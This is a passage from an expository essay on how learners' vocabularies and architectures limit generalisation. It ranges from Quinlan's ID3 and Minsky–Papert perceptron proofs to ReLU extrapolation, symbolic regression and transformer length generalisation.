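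People had hoped that learning from examples would ease the shortage of expert knowledge in programs. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, explains that experts are good at supplying examples but can rarely describe their own reasoning, and that engineers who interviewed them were content with one working rule per day. Quinlan's two months suggest that some of this labour had moved from writing rules to finding attributes. Still, according to Shapiro, Quinlan's machine-made descriptions ran five times as efficiently as the best that people had written.

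Quinlan trained on complete databases, so his exact trees are limited evidence about prediction. When the examples cover every possible case, as Shapiro puts it, the learned rule compactly replaces the facts and does not predict new ones. The complete databases also let Quinlan know that his attributes were adequate. Two examples with the same attribute values but different classes prove that the attributes are inadequate for the whole task, but a sample without such a clash does not prove them adequate for positions outside it, as the 25 attributes had shown.

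In separate experiments, Quinlan tested prediction by training ID3 on a random fifth of the 715 descriptions. The resulting trees classified just over 84% of the others correctly, compared with about 65% for always giving the more common answer. In a simpler domain with 1,987 descriptions, the same procedure reached 98%. The attributes were adequate in both domains, so a perfect tree existed, but ID3 did not find it from a fifth of the data. An adequate vocabulary therefore does not guarantee that a learner will find the right answer.

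### Powers of the cosine

Utgoff and Mitchell illustrate an inexpressible rule with a problem from calculus. A program is to learn when a certain method of integration works. Applied to the seventh power of the cosine, the method splits off one factor, rewrites the rest with cos²*x* = 1 − sin²*x*, and substitutes *u* for sin *x*:

$$\int\cos^7x\,dx=\int(\cos^2x)^3\cos x\,dx=\int(1-\sin^2x)^3\cos x\,dx=\int(1-u^2)^3\,du$$

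The last bracket multiplies out to 1 − 3*u*² + 3*u*⁴ − *u*⁶, which is easy to integrate term by term. The method works only when the power is odd. If we split one factor off cos⁶*x*, five remain, so the bracket has to be raised to the power 5/2 and no longer multiplies out to a polynomial.

The program's language arranges its terms in a hierarchy. Exponents such as 5 and 7 fall under "integer", which falls under "real number". The hierarchy has no term for odd integers.

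Suppose that the program is given two positive examples, cos⁵*x* and cos⁷*x*. The narrowest available description that covers both is "the cosine to an integer power", and every other description that covers both is broader. Every candidate in the version space therefore wrongly includes all the even powers, such as cos²*x*. Rivest and Sloan's precaution of answering only when all the candidates agree would not help here. More odd powers, however many, would not help either, because cos⁹*x* and cos¹¹*x* also fit the mistaken rule.

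A negative example such as cos⁶*x* empties the version space. Every description in the language that covers the fifth and seventh powers also covers the sixth, so none fits all three examples. Utgoff and Mitchell take this visible failure as proof that the bias is inappropriate, provided that the trainer has labelled the examples correctly.

Allowing "or" would restore agreement with the examples, but the program could then settle on "the fifth or the seventh power", which fits all three and leaves out the ninth. Utgoff and Mitchell wanted a term that would also be correct for powers the program had not seen, and they showed how analysing the solution steps could yield "odd integer".

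The vocabulary for describing single cases was adequate throughout, because each description included the exponent. If the designers had recorded only that the exponent was an integer, cos⁵*x* and cos⁶*x* would have had the same description, and no rule could have separated them. Leaving a distinction out of only the language for rules can therefore make a rule inexpressible, and leaving it out of the case descriptions too makes the vocabulary inadequate. Quinlan used the same attributes for cases and for trees, so any distinction he omitted was missing from both.

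### How tolerance of noise hides the problem

The empty version space and the pair of clashing examples are both useful warnings, but they appear only if the revealing example turns up and the learner is required to fit every example it receives. Learners that work with real data usually drop that requirement, for good reason.

Quinlan explains why with a table of fourteen Saturday mornings, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind and marked as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. Two of the mornings are hot, humid and calm, but one is sunny and unsuitable while the other is overcast and suitable. If someone mistakenly records the sunny morning as overcast, the two mornings have identical descriptions but different labels, so adequate attributes look inadequate. Medical records contain many such errors. Blood tests give false readings, assessors disagree about whether a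 patient's build is medium or heavy, and some recorded diagnoses are wrong, so a program that stopped whenever identical descriptions had different labels would rarely finish.

Quinlan changed ID3 in two ways. The program now splits a group of examples on an attribute only if a statistical test gives high confidence, such as 99%, that the attribute is relevant. If no relevant attribute remains and the group still contains both classes, the program gives the whole group a single label.

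Suppose eight examples in such a group are positive and two are negative. The program could record 0.8 as the probability that a case is positive, or it could label every case in the group positive. Quinlan found that labelling by majority gave fewer errors. Here it would misclassify two cases in ten, whereas answering "positive" at random with probability 0.8 would misclassify 3.2 on average.

If the two exceptions are clerical mistakes, the program is right to ignore them. But if they belong to a kind of case that the attributes cannot distinguish, the tree will be wrong about every case of that kind, and nothing will mark those answers as different from its others. The tree no longer records the conflict between records that could have exposed the missing attribute. Keeping the figure of 0.8 would preserve a trace of that conflict, but the figure would be the same whether two records were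 faulty or an attribute was missing.

The cosine example goes wrong in the same way. If eighteen of twenty exercises have odd powers and two have even ones, the rule "any integer power" is wrong about two of them, so a learner that allows for 10% of its labels to be wrong will accept it. A strict learner's version space would become empty at the first even power, but the tolerant learner's rule still scores about 90% on further exercises with the same mixture. On exercises with as many even powers as odd, the rule is wrong half the time.

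A learner that tolerates some mismatch with its training data copes well with random errors. Quinlan took a chess task with 39 attributes and 551 descriptions, replaced some of the recorded values with random ones, trained a decision tree on the damaged data and tested it on freshly damaged copies. Replacing values at a rate of 5% led to an error rate of 1.3% when the noise was in the most sensitive attribute, 2.6% when it was in the class labels and 11.9% when it was in all the attributes. At high noise levels, a tree trained on damaged examples classified damaged cases better than the correct tree did.

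These results concern random damage, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a missing distinction, which are not random. Random mistakes are spread over many kinds of case and tend to cancel out as examples accumulate. When a distinction is missing, the learner misclassifies the same cases each time, and more examples only make it more certain of the majority answer.

Even when a failure is detected, its cause is ambiguous. The lecture notes *Concept Learning* list two conditions for a version space to converge on the correct concept: the training examples contain no errors, and the hypothesis space contains the concept. An empty version space shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which. The diagnosis then depends on whether someone trusts the labels or the language more. In practice, people often blame the labels, since correcting or discarding an awkward example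 is much less work than finding a new attribute.

### Parity and the perceptron

Someone could add the missing term to Utgoff and Mitchell's language once they had thought of it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a case in which one can prove how much a vocabulary must contain to express a rule.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, define a perceptron by a fixed set of partial predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a picture. Training chooses a weight for each test and a threshold. The perceptron then answers "yes" to a picture *X* exactly when

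$$\sum_{\varphi}\alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(X)>\theta,$$

where φ(*X*) is 1 if *X* passes the test φ and 0 if it does not, $\alpha_\varphi$ is the weight of that test, and θ is the threshold. The partial predicates are the primitives from which the perceptron builds its rules, and weighted voting is the only permitted way of combining them.

Researchers already knew that the standard training procedure for perceptrons would find suitable weights whenever they existed. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) noted that hardly anybody had asked when they do exist. They classified each property of pictures by its order, the smallest number *k* such that some perceptron can recognise the property with tests that each look at no more than *k* points. Convexity has an order of at most three, because a figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and each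 such check involves three points. Parity, whether the number of black points is odd, has the highest possible order. Its order equals the number of points in the picture, so at least one test has to look at all of them.

Three points are enough to show why. Suppose every test depends on at most two of them. We can write any such test as a weighted sum of a constant, checks that a single point is black, and checks that both points of a pair are black. For example, "exactly one of points 1 and 2 is black" is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if point *i* is black and 0 if it is white.

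Parity depends on how many points are black and not on which. Weights that work will therefore still work if we rearrange the three points, and so will the average of the weights over all six arrangements. After averaging, the three single points share one weight, *b*, and the three pairs share another, *c*. A picture with *t* black points contains *t*(*t* − 1)/2 black pairs, so its score is

$$S(t)=a+bt+c\,\frac{t(t-1)}{2}.$$

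To recognise parity, the score has to rise above the threshold as *t* goes from 0 to 1, fall back below it as *t* goes from 1 to 2, and rise above it again as *t* goes from 2 to 3. The score changes by *b*, *b* + *c* and *b* + 2*c* in these three steps. The second change is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can make it negative while the other two are positive.

The general proof works the same way. If each test looks at no more than *k* points, the averaged score is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *k*, so it can cross the threshold at most *k* times. Parity on *n* points requires *n* crossings, so *k* must be at least *n*.

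The table shows how far one can get with three points and a threshold of zero.

| Black points | Odd? | Single points, weight 1 | Pairs added, weight −2 | Triple added, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | −3 | 1 |

With single points and pairs, the perceptron classifies seven of the eight possible pictures correctly and gets only the entirely black one wrong. All eight have different descriptions, so the vocabulary is adequate and the error comes from the rule. If the training examples leave out the black picture, these weights fit all of them and the error goes unnoticed. If the black picture is included, the training procedure never fits all eight and keeps adjusting the weights unless its user accepts one error in eight and stops it.

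The check on all three points solves the problem, but the number of checks and the size of the weights grow steeply with the size of the picture. By the pattern in the table, a perceptron for 20 points needs more than a million checks, one for every non-empty group of points, and its largest weight is over half a million. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron whose tests all ask whether every point in some group is black needs every one of these groups to compute parity. According to *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of *Perceptrons*, storing the weights for parity may take much more memory than storing the list of pictures to accept, in which case the perceptron has not summarised the list at all.

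A simple learner succeeds when somebody has put most of the answer into its primitives. If one of the tests supplied is "the number of black points is odd", for example, that test alone gives the answer. Minsky and Papert excluded such solutions because they would have left nothing to study, but Quinlan's months of work on chess attributes were a legitimate use of the same approach.

Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, is a more ordinary property than parity. Minsky and Papert show that a perceptron cannot recognise it if each of its tests covers only a small region. They take a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, so it has to raise the perceptron's score above the threshold. A different change at the right end also joins them, so it has to raise the score above the threshold too. No test covers both ends, so making both changes raises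 the score by the sum of the two increases. The perceptron therefore calls the figure connected, even though the two changes together leave it in two pieces.

A perceptron can be unable to recognise when two properties hold together, even if each is easy to recognise alone. Suppose a picture is divided into three regions of equal size. A perceptron whose tests each look at one point can tell whether the first region has more black points than the third, and another can do the same for the second and third. Minsky and Papert proved that if the number of points per test has a fixed limit, perceptrons cannot recognise, for regions of every size, whether both statements are true.

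### What hidden layers changed

Networks with an extra layer can express parity easily, and Minsky and Papert knew this in 1967. They described a machine proposed by Augusto Gamba in which each partial predicate is a small perceptron that can take input from the whole picture. For three points, one unit switches on if at least one point is black, a second if at least two are, and a third if all three are. The first output minus the second plus the third is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for zero, one, two and three black points. For *n* points this takes *n* intermediate units, whereas the earlier construction took nearly 2ⁿ checks.

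The theorem still holds, since every one of these units looks at every point. In an online comment posted under his name, Minsky rightly objects to the popular belief that later training methods refuted the book. The theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, and a better method of finding weights cannot change that. But he goes too far when he adds that networks with more layers recognise more patterns only by using exponentially more resources, because parity needs only *n* units.

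He also overstates how many layers a network without loops would need to detect connectedness. He says it would need about as many layers as there are points, though he admits that he has no decent proof. Such a network can first compute which black squares touch, then which are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight. Twelve doublings, with a couple of layers for each, cover any path in a picture of 4,096 squares, though the number of units would be enormous.

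Researchers had lacked a good way to train hidden units, the units between input and output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams write in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that in networks with only inputs and outputs, "the coding provided by the external world must suffice." Back-propagation, which they also described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), applies gradient descent to the weights in every layer. This turns the hidden units into tests that nobody wrote down in advance, so the designer no longer has to supply the partial predicates, only the raw input and enough units.

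This greatly reduces the risk that a rule cannot be expressed, but it cannot fix an inadequate vocabulary. Hidden units compute their values from the input, so two cases with the same input get the same output, however many layers the network has. A network given Quinlan's 25 attributes would have had to give the same answer to positions that needed different ones, as ID3 did.

The additional freedom also mostly removes one warning sign, the failure to find any rule that fits the examples. A network with enough hidden units can fit almost any labels as long as the cases have different descriptions. Given the exponents 5 and 7 as positive examples and 6 as a negative one, it would fit all three. It might have learned "odd numbers" or "anything but six", and its training score would be perfect either way.

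## How far beyond the training range does a learned rule stay correct?

When a network predicts a number instead of a label, the shape of its units' activation function often shows how it will treat cases outside the range of its training examples. A network's training score does not show this, whether it predicts numbers or labels.

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, its output is flat on one side of a bend and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of ReLUs adds up these bent lines, so its output consists of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit. More layers allow more bends, but the pieces stay straight. Since the number of bends is finite, the output is a single straight line everywhere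 beyond the last one.

Suppose a network learns *y* = *x*² from examples with *x* between 0 and 2. It can follow the curve closely there. With twenty pieces of equal width, its error need never exceed 0.00125. Beyond 2 it has no examples that would make it bend again, so it continues at roughly the slope of the curve at that point, which is 4. At *x* = 10 it gives

$$4+4\times(10-2)=36,$$

but the true value is 100. A closer fit between 0 and 2 would not help, because it would only bring the last slope nearer to 4 and the answer nearer to 36.

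| *x* | Straight line | *x*² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 | 6.25 | 4% |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 11% |
| 5 | 16 | 25 | 36% |
| 10 | 36 | 100 | 64% |

The line falls short by (*x* − 2)², so the network's usable range depends on how much error is acceptable. The error stays within 5% up to about *x* = 2.6 and within 10% up to about *x* = 2.9.

A learner with squaring among its primitives can state the rule *y* = *x*² and gives 100 at *x* = 10, which is right only if the square law continues that far. A dropped object falls a distance proportional to the square of the time until air resistance stops it from accelerating, then falls at a constant speed. If the square law changed to a straight line in this way, abruptly at *x* = 2, the network's 36 would be correct, not 100. The network would also be right if the law were a straight line throughout, such as *y* = 3*x*. Examples between 0 and 2 cannot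 be used to tell whether a square law continues, just as emeralds examined before 2030 cannot be used to tell "green" from "grue".

Other units fail in other ways. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted *x*² between −3 and 3 with three kinds of unit. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in straight lines. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, kept growing on both sides. Each GELU unit levels off on only one side, and some of the network's units grew to the left while others grew to the right. At *x* = 200 the GELU network gave about 1,100, where *x*² is 40,000, but between −6 and 6 it stayed closer to the true curve than the other two.

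### When a trained network turns straight

A ReLU network must become straight eventually, but it could in principle bend many more times first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that training makes this happen quickly. Let *f* be a trained network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Choose a direction **v** from the origin, go a distance *t* along it, and then take a further step *h*. For every direction there is a constant slope $\beta_{\mathbf v}$ such that, for any ε > 0,

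$$\left|\frac{f(t\mathbf v+h\mathbf v)-f(t\mathbf v)}{h}-\beta_{\mathbf v}\right|<\varepsilon$$

once *t* is of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes squared error, an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps.

Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they measured how straight the output was along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data. A straight line explained over 99% of the variation in more than 96% of cases. As the theorem implies, the networks could not extrapolate quadratic, cosine or square-root functions.

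A neural network can extrapolate a linear function only if its training examples vary in enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that the network converges to the true function as examples accumulate if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In one experiment, they held one input at 0.1 throughout training, and the networks often failed on test examples where that input varied. Similarly, the learner in the sparse-feature example wrongly settled on *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ because *x*₂ had always been 0 in its training data.

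A unit's activation function works like a primitive in the network's description vocabulary. Xu and colleagues found that networks of tanh units (a type of sigmoid) extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions. Networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratics with two layers but failed with four, even though both had the right primitive, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

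### Building the minimum into a network

Designers can also supply an operation that the units lack. Xu and colleagues studied this using the task of finding shortest paths. The input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads of known length. A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. A small learned network processes each neighbour's list, and a fixed operation, usually addition, combines the results.

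A classic method for finding shortest paths, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, has the same structure. If *d*ₖ(*u*) is the shortest distance from the start to node *u* in at most *k* steps, and *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the edge from *v* to *u*, then

$$d_k(u)=\min_v\left[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\right].$$

For example, suppose a town has two neighbours. One is 3 km from the start and joined to the town by a 4 km road, and the other is 7 km from the start and joined by a 1 km road. The two routes are 7 and 8 km long, so the shortest distance is 7 km. A network that combines neighbours by taking the minimum only has to learn to add each neighbour's distance to the length of its road. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it. If the network sums over neighbours instead, the learned part has to approximate the minimum with straight-line pieces, which it can do only within the training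 range.

The experiment used 10,000 training graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5. The 2,500 test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in one version edge lengths went up to 10. On these larger graphs, networks with the minimum built in extrapolated well and those that summed did not. The difference was smaller within the training range. But the start and the destination were never more than a few steps apart, and every network ran exactly three rounds of updates. The experiment shows that the rule carried over to larger graphs and longer edges, but not whether it would carry over to routes with more steps.

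A network with the right operation built in also needs suitable training examples. For the minimum networks, errors rose when the training graphs had very few or very many edges. In a simpler task, Xu and colleagues built the maximum into a network that had to find the largest number of neighbours of any node. It extrapolated from graphs of 20 to 30 nodes to graphs of 50 to 100, but did worse if all the training graphs were, for example, cycles. Every node in a cycle has two neighbours, so the rule "always answer 2" fits those examples perfectly.

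Changing the description of the cases can have the same effect as changing the network. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of three stars from their masses, positions and velocities. The networks failed when the masses doubled or the stars came closer together than in training. They extrapolated better when each pair of stars had an extra feature,

$$\frac{m_v\,(\mathbf x_v-\mathbf x_u)}{\lVert\mathbf x_v-\mathbf x_u\rVert^3},$$

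where $m_v$ is the mass of star *v* and **x** stands for position. This adds no information, because one can compute it from the masses and positions already in the description. The vocabulary was adequate before and after. But the new feature is Newton's law of gravitation without its constant, so the network only had to learn to add up the pulls and multiply by a number. As with Quinlan's chess attributes, people had supplied most of the answer.

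### Formulas built from a list of operators

Symbolic regression produces an explicit formula instead of a set of weights. The user supplies operators, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and the program searches for a combination of them that fits the data. Equation learners search by gradient descent in a network whose units are the operators.

When a learner's list of available functions and operations contains what the formula needs, the result can be accurate at any distance from the training data. Rocha and colleagues gave a search program 1,200 values of sin(*x*² + *y*²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin. It recovered the formula, and on the more distant points where they tested it, up to 4 from the origin, its errors were around 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. A ReLU network had an error of 2.33 at those distances, although the true values lie between −1 and 1. Replacing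 its units with sine units made it fit the training data many times better, but its error beyond them was still between 1.10 and 1.31, worse than always answering 0. Sine units apply the sine to weighted sums of their inputs, but this formula also needs squares. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine from the search program's list, it returned the best formula it could build from the rest, with no warning that the formula was wrong.

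A formula built from the wrong operators can extrapolate much worse than a straight line. Suppose the true law is sin *x*, the examples lie between 0 and 1, and the list contains only addition, subtraction, multiplication and constants. The formula

$$x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}$$

is then never wrong by more than 0.0002 within the training range. At *x* = 10 it gives about 677, where the truth is −0.54. A ReLU network that continues at the slope of the sine curve at 1 gives about 5.7. Both are wrong, but high powers carry a small misfit away much faster than a line does.

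Recent benchmarks make the limits of the operator list explicit. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) labels its test formulas as solvable or unsolvable. The solvable ones include sums of powers up to *x*⁶ and combinations of sine and cosine, while the unsolvable ones include √*x* and log(*x* + 1) + log(*x*²). This suggests that its operator list includes sine but not roots or logarithms.

The rules for combining operators matter too. The formula-writing network in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) trained only on expressions with at most seven operators, including at most two that take a single input, such as sine. Some benchmark formulas were too complex for it, even though it had the operators they required. On three simpler formulas, it found the correct form in all ten runs, and its mean squared error outside the training range, over a domain twice as wide, was between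 0.00005 and 0.0065. Some error remains because a program that finds the right form still has to estimate the constants from data.

A learner with the right operators may still fail to find the correct formula. In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025), the best program, PySR, recovered the exact formula in about 45% of problems, while polynomial fitting, a far simpler method, recovered it in 13%. Several of the other programs were transformers trained on large collections of examples to write formulas. The best of these recovered 31% of formulas when the problems resembled its training data, and all of them did worse when the problems did not.

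Researchers disagree about how to score these programs. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) reports errors inside and outside the training range separately, because flexible methods often do well inside it and fail outside it. *ERBench* (2026) counts only recovery of the true formula, arguing that a given set of points outside the range may not be enough to tell a right formula from a wrong one. This standard is sound for a benchmark whose designers know the formula. In ordinary use nobody knows it, so users can apply only the weaker test of measuring error outside the range, and only if they have data from there.

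### Longer sequences

For text, arithmetic and program code, inputs usually go beyond the training range by being longer. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, an unusually large study at the time, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500.

The hierarchy in their title, devised by the linguist Noam Chomsky, ranks tasks by the kind of memory they need. To check parity, a machine that reads one symbol at a time only has to remember whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. Reversing a string requires a stack, a pile where items can be added and removed only at the top. Repeating a string requires a tape, on which the machine can move back and forth. Delétang and colleagues tested plain recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time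 and update a state of fixed size. They compared these with LSTMs (recurrent networks that can also count), recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, and transformers, which process all the symbols at once.

| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
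| Repeat a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

The figures are the percentage of output symbols that were correct on the longer sequences, where guessing gives 50%. Many of the failing networks had fitted the training data perfectly, and neither more data nor more training helped them. Adding a stack or a tape did help, in the same way that the minimum did with shortest paths.

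Each score is the best of ten training runs, so a high score shows that the design can learn the task but not that it does so reliably. Delétang and colleagues also point out that a low score means only that training did not find suitable weights, which may still exist. Their transformers had to produce the whole answer at once, whereas a language model produces one token at a time and can use its earlier output as input. The transformers' errors were probably due in part to how they represent position. Delétang and colleagues found that the values in the first layer looked similar for sequences of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for sequences of 150.

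### Short programs for transformers

The hierarchy predicted transformers' results poorly. They failed at parity, which needs almost no memory, but scored 91.9% on a sorting task that ranks much higher. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a better match for transformers, a small programming language called RASP-L whose operations imitate a transformer's layers. A RASP-L program can transform each symbol separately or, at each position, combine information from earlier positions. It can do almost no arithmetic on positions, and it cannot contain loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

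Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for it, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. The conjecture assumes that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its examples. Solomonoff's predictor also favours short programs, but someone has to choose its language, whereas a transformer's architecture fixes the language. Experiments can test whether RASP-L is the right one.

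A small change to a copying task can affect whether a transformer succeeds on strings longer than those it was trained on. If every symbol in a string occurs only once, the transformer can copy the string by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original and writing the one that follows. This method can be written as a short program, and models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string consists only of *a*s and *b*s, the last symbol occurs in many places, so the transformer has to keep track of exact positions. No short program is known for this, and the models failed on longer strings.

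The other tasks followed the same pattern. Models trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 steps were almost perfect on sequences of 100 steps, but not if all the training sequences had the same length. For parity and ordinary addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues then changed how the hard tasks were described, but not the tasks themselves, so that short programs existed for them. For addition, they put matching letters before the digits, so that a model could pair digits without counting positions, and wrote the answer from right to left, so that it could handle each carry as it arose. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits then gave perfect answers to 50-digit sums, even when a carry ran through the whole number. For parity, they had the model write down after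 each 1 whether the total so far was odd or even, and most models trained on lengths above 35 were right at length 50. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds the missing loop to the network instead, by running the same layers as many times as the problem requires, and reports better results on longer inputs for copying, parity and addition.

A weakness of RASP-L is that a task counts as hard when nobody has managed to write a short program for it. A later language, C-RASP, is precise enough for proofs. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts, so they can check, for example, whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that if a C-RASP program exists for a task, a transformer will generalise to longer inputs. The paper also tested transformers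 on several tasks that they can express in principle, and they handled longer inputs only where C-RASP predicted it, so being able to express a task does not guarantee that a transformer will extrapolate it.

The proof relies on an idealised account of training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this as a series of transformers, trained on ever greater lengths, that settle on the same algorithm. The proof also doesn't show that transformers fail when no suitable program exists. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), which applies the theory to copying and lookup, treats success as guaranteed under the theory's assumptions when a program exists, but says only that earlier experiments suggest failure otherwise.

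*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extended those experiments to greater lengths, training transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on tasks with a C-RASP program but fell steadily with length on the others. The pattern held across different random starting weights.

A guarantee of eventual success may still be useless in practice, because it does not specify how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but notes that no general method can calculate the necessary length. It gives the example of restricted versions of parity in which a string can contain at most *k* ones. If *k* is four, for example, a program only has to check whether there are exactly one or three ones. A C-RASP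 program exists for every *k*, so the theory predicts success however large *k* is. For a limited form of C-RASP, an earlier result gives a necessary length that is exponential in the program's size. The 2026 paper reduces this to a polynomial if the strings are measured after their repetitions are compressed.

### Does correct extrapolation need the exact rule?

In the cases of ReLU networks, shortest paths, formulas and sequences, a learner extrapolated well when its language contained the rule or something close to it. Rocha and colleagues claim more generally that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses to answer is structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree on every possible input. A computer that multiplies *x* by itself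 meets this criterion despite rounding, but a set of straight line segments fitted to *x*² does not, however small its error on the examples.

Rocha and colleagues separate two conditions: representability, which means that the learner can express the true rule, and observability, which means that the examples are enough to identify it. A ReLU network can express a zigzag with fifty teeth exactly, but if the examples cover only three of them, it will not reproduce the other forty-seven. The absolute value |*x*| has a single bend, so a network trained on both sides of it extrapolates almost perfectly. Rocha and colleagues use this success as a control, arguing that if too little data or poor training caused the failures elsewhere, the network should have trouble here too.

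The criterion applies to each answer separately, not to a whole system. An answer is limited by every fitted part that contributes to it. In the shortest-path network, for example, the minimum is exact, while the addition is fitted but linear, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. Checking the fitted parts behind each answer is a practical way to examine a design before anyone runs it.

Rocha and colleagues claim only that the criterion explains the known successes and failures better than architecture, capacity, data or scale do, and they don't present it as a theorem. They limit the claim about unbounded errors to networks that predict unrestricted numbers and do not normalise their internal values. In other settings, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant when its inputs are far from the training data. They also grant that a sigmoid network can stay close to a function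 that levels off outside the training range, even though the network has learned nothing about that region.

The criterion is close to true by definition if "generalises" means agreeing on every possible input, but it has many counterexamples if the word means giving answers good enough for some purpose. The line that continues *x*² stays within 5% of the curve up to about *x* = 2.6. Transformers that had learned to count were almost perfect at twice the training length, although Zhou and colleagues neither expect nor observe perfect accuracy at every length. Newton's law of gravitation does not exactly describe the process that moves the planets, and Einstein's theory has replaced it, but astronomers used it to predict where to look for Neptune before anyone had identified the planet.

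An argument about chains of steps gives exactness more practical weight. Suppose each of *n* steps adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error it receives by at most *L*. The bound that Rocha and colleagues derive then becomes

$$e_n\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

A chain of exact steps stays exact. If each approximate step adds an error of up to ε = 0.0001 and multiplies the error it receives by up to *L*, the total error after twenty steps can reach about 105 when *L* is 2. The total is at most 0.002 when *L* is 1, and when *L* is ½ it never exceeds 0.0002, however long the chain. Approximate steps are therefore safe in a long chain as long as each one shrinks the errors it receives.

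Some trained networks may work like this. When Delétang and colleagues examined a recurrent network that had learned parity, its internal states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol. If every update pulls the state back towards the centre of a cluster, small errors disappear instead of adding up, which would explain a score of 100% at lengths up to 500. The network's arithmetic is still fitted and approximate. Rocha and colleagues could reply that such a network has in effect found the exact rule. That may be true, but it makes an exact rule harder to distinguish from a good approximation. Delétang and colleagues also found that accuracy declined slightly with length on some tasks they counted as successes, which they attribute to an accumulation of small numerical errors.

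Rocha and colleagues would give up their position under conditions that leave little room for such cases. One condition is that a fitted system exactly matches a process not made of straight pieces, with no decline, on new cases chosen to make it fail. No approximation can meet this condition, however useful it is. Another condition, which is easier to test, is that performance outside the training range, on a process the network cannot represent, keeps improving with more data or parameters at a rate that does not fall to zero.

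Applying the criterion to a particular prediction requires knowing the process that produced the data, which is usually what the learner was supposed to find. Without knowing the process, it is often still possible to calculate how far a straight line will stay within a given error, provided there is a known limit on how sharply the quantity curves. For *x*², whose slope rises by 2 per unit, this calculation gives the (*x* − 2)² in the table above. The limit has to come from measurements beyond *x* = 2 or from a theory of the process, because the examples between 0 and 2 do not provide it.

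## Do systems that learn their own features escape the designer's vocabulary?

Quinlan needed about two months to find the 49 attributes for his three-ply chess problem. A network with hidden layers learns its features by gradient descent, so nobody has to think of them beforehand. The best arguments that this frees a learner from its designer's vocabulary come from approximation theory and the history of AI.

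### Fixed and adjustable features

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared two ways of approximating a function of *d* inputs with *n* terms. In one, a designer picks *n* functions in advance, and training decides only how much weight each gets, as in a perceptron. In the other, the terms are the units of a network with one hidden layer:

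$$f_n(x)=c_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k\,\phi(a_k\cdot x+b_k)$$

Here φ is a sigmoid. Training sets the weights $c_k$ and also $a_k$ and $b_k$, which determine what each unit responds to.

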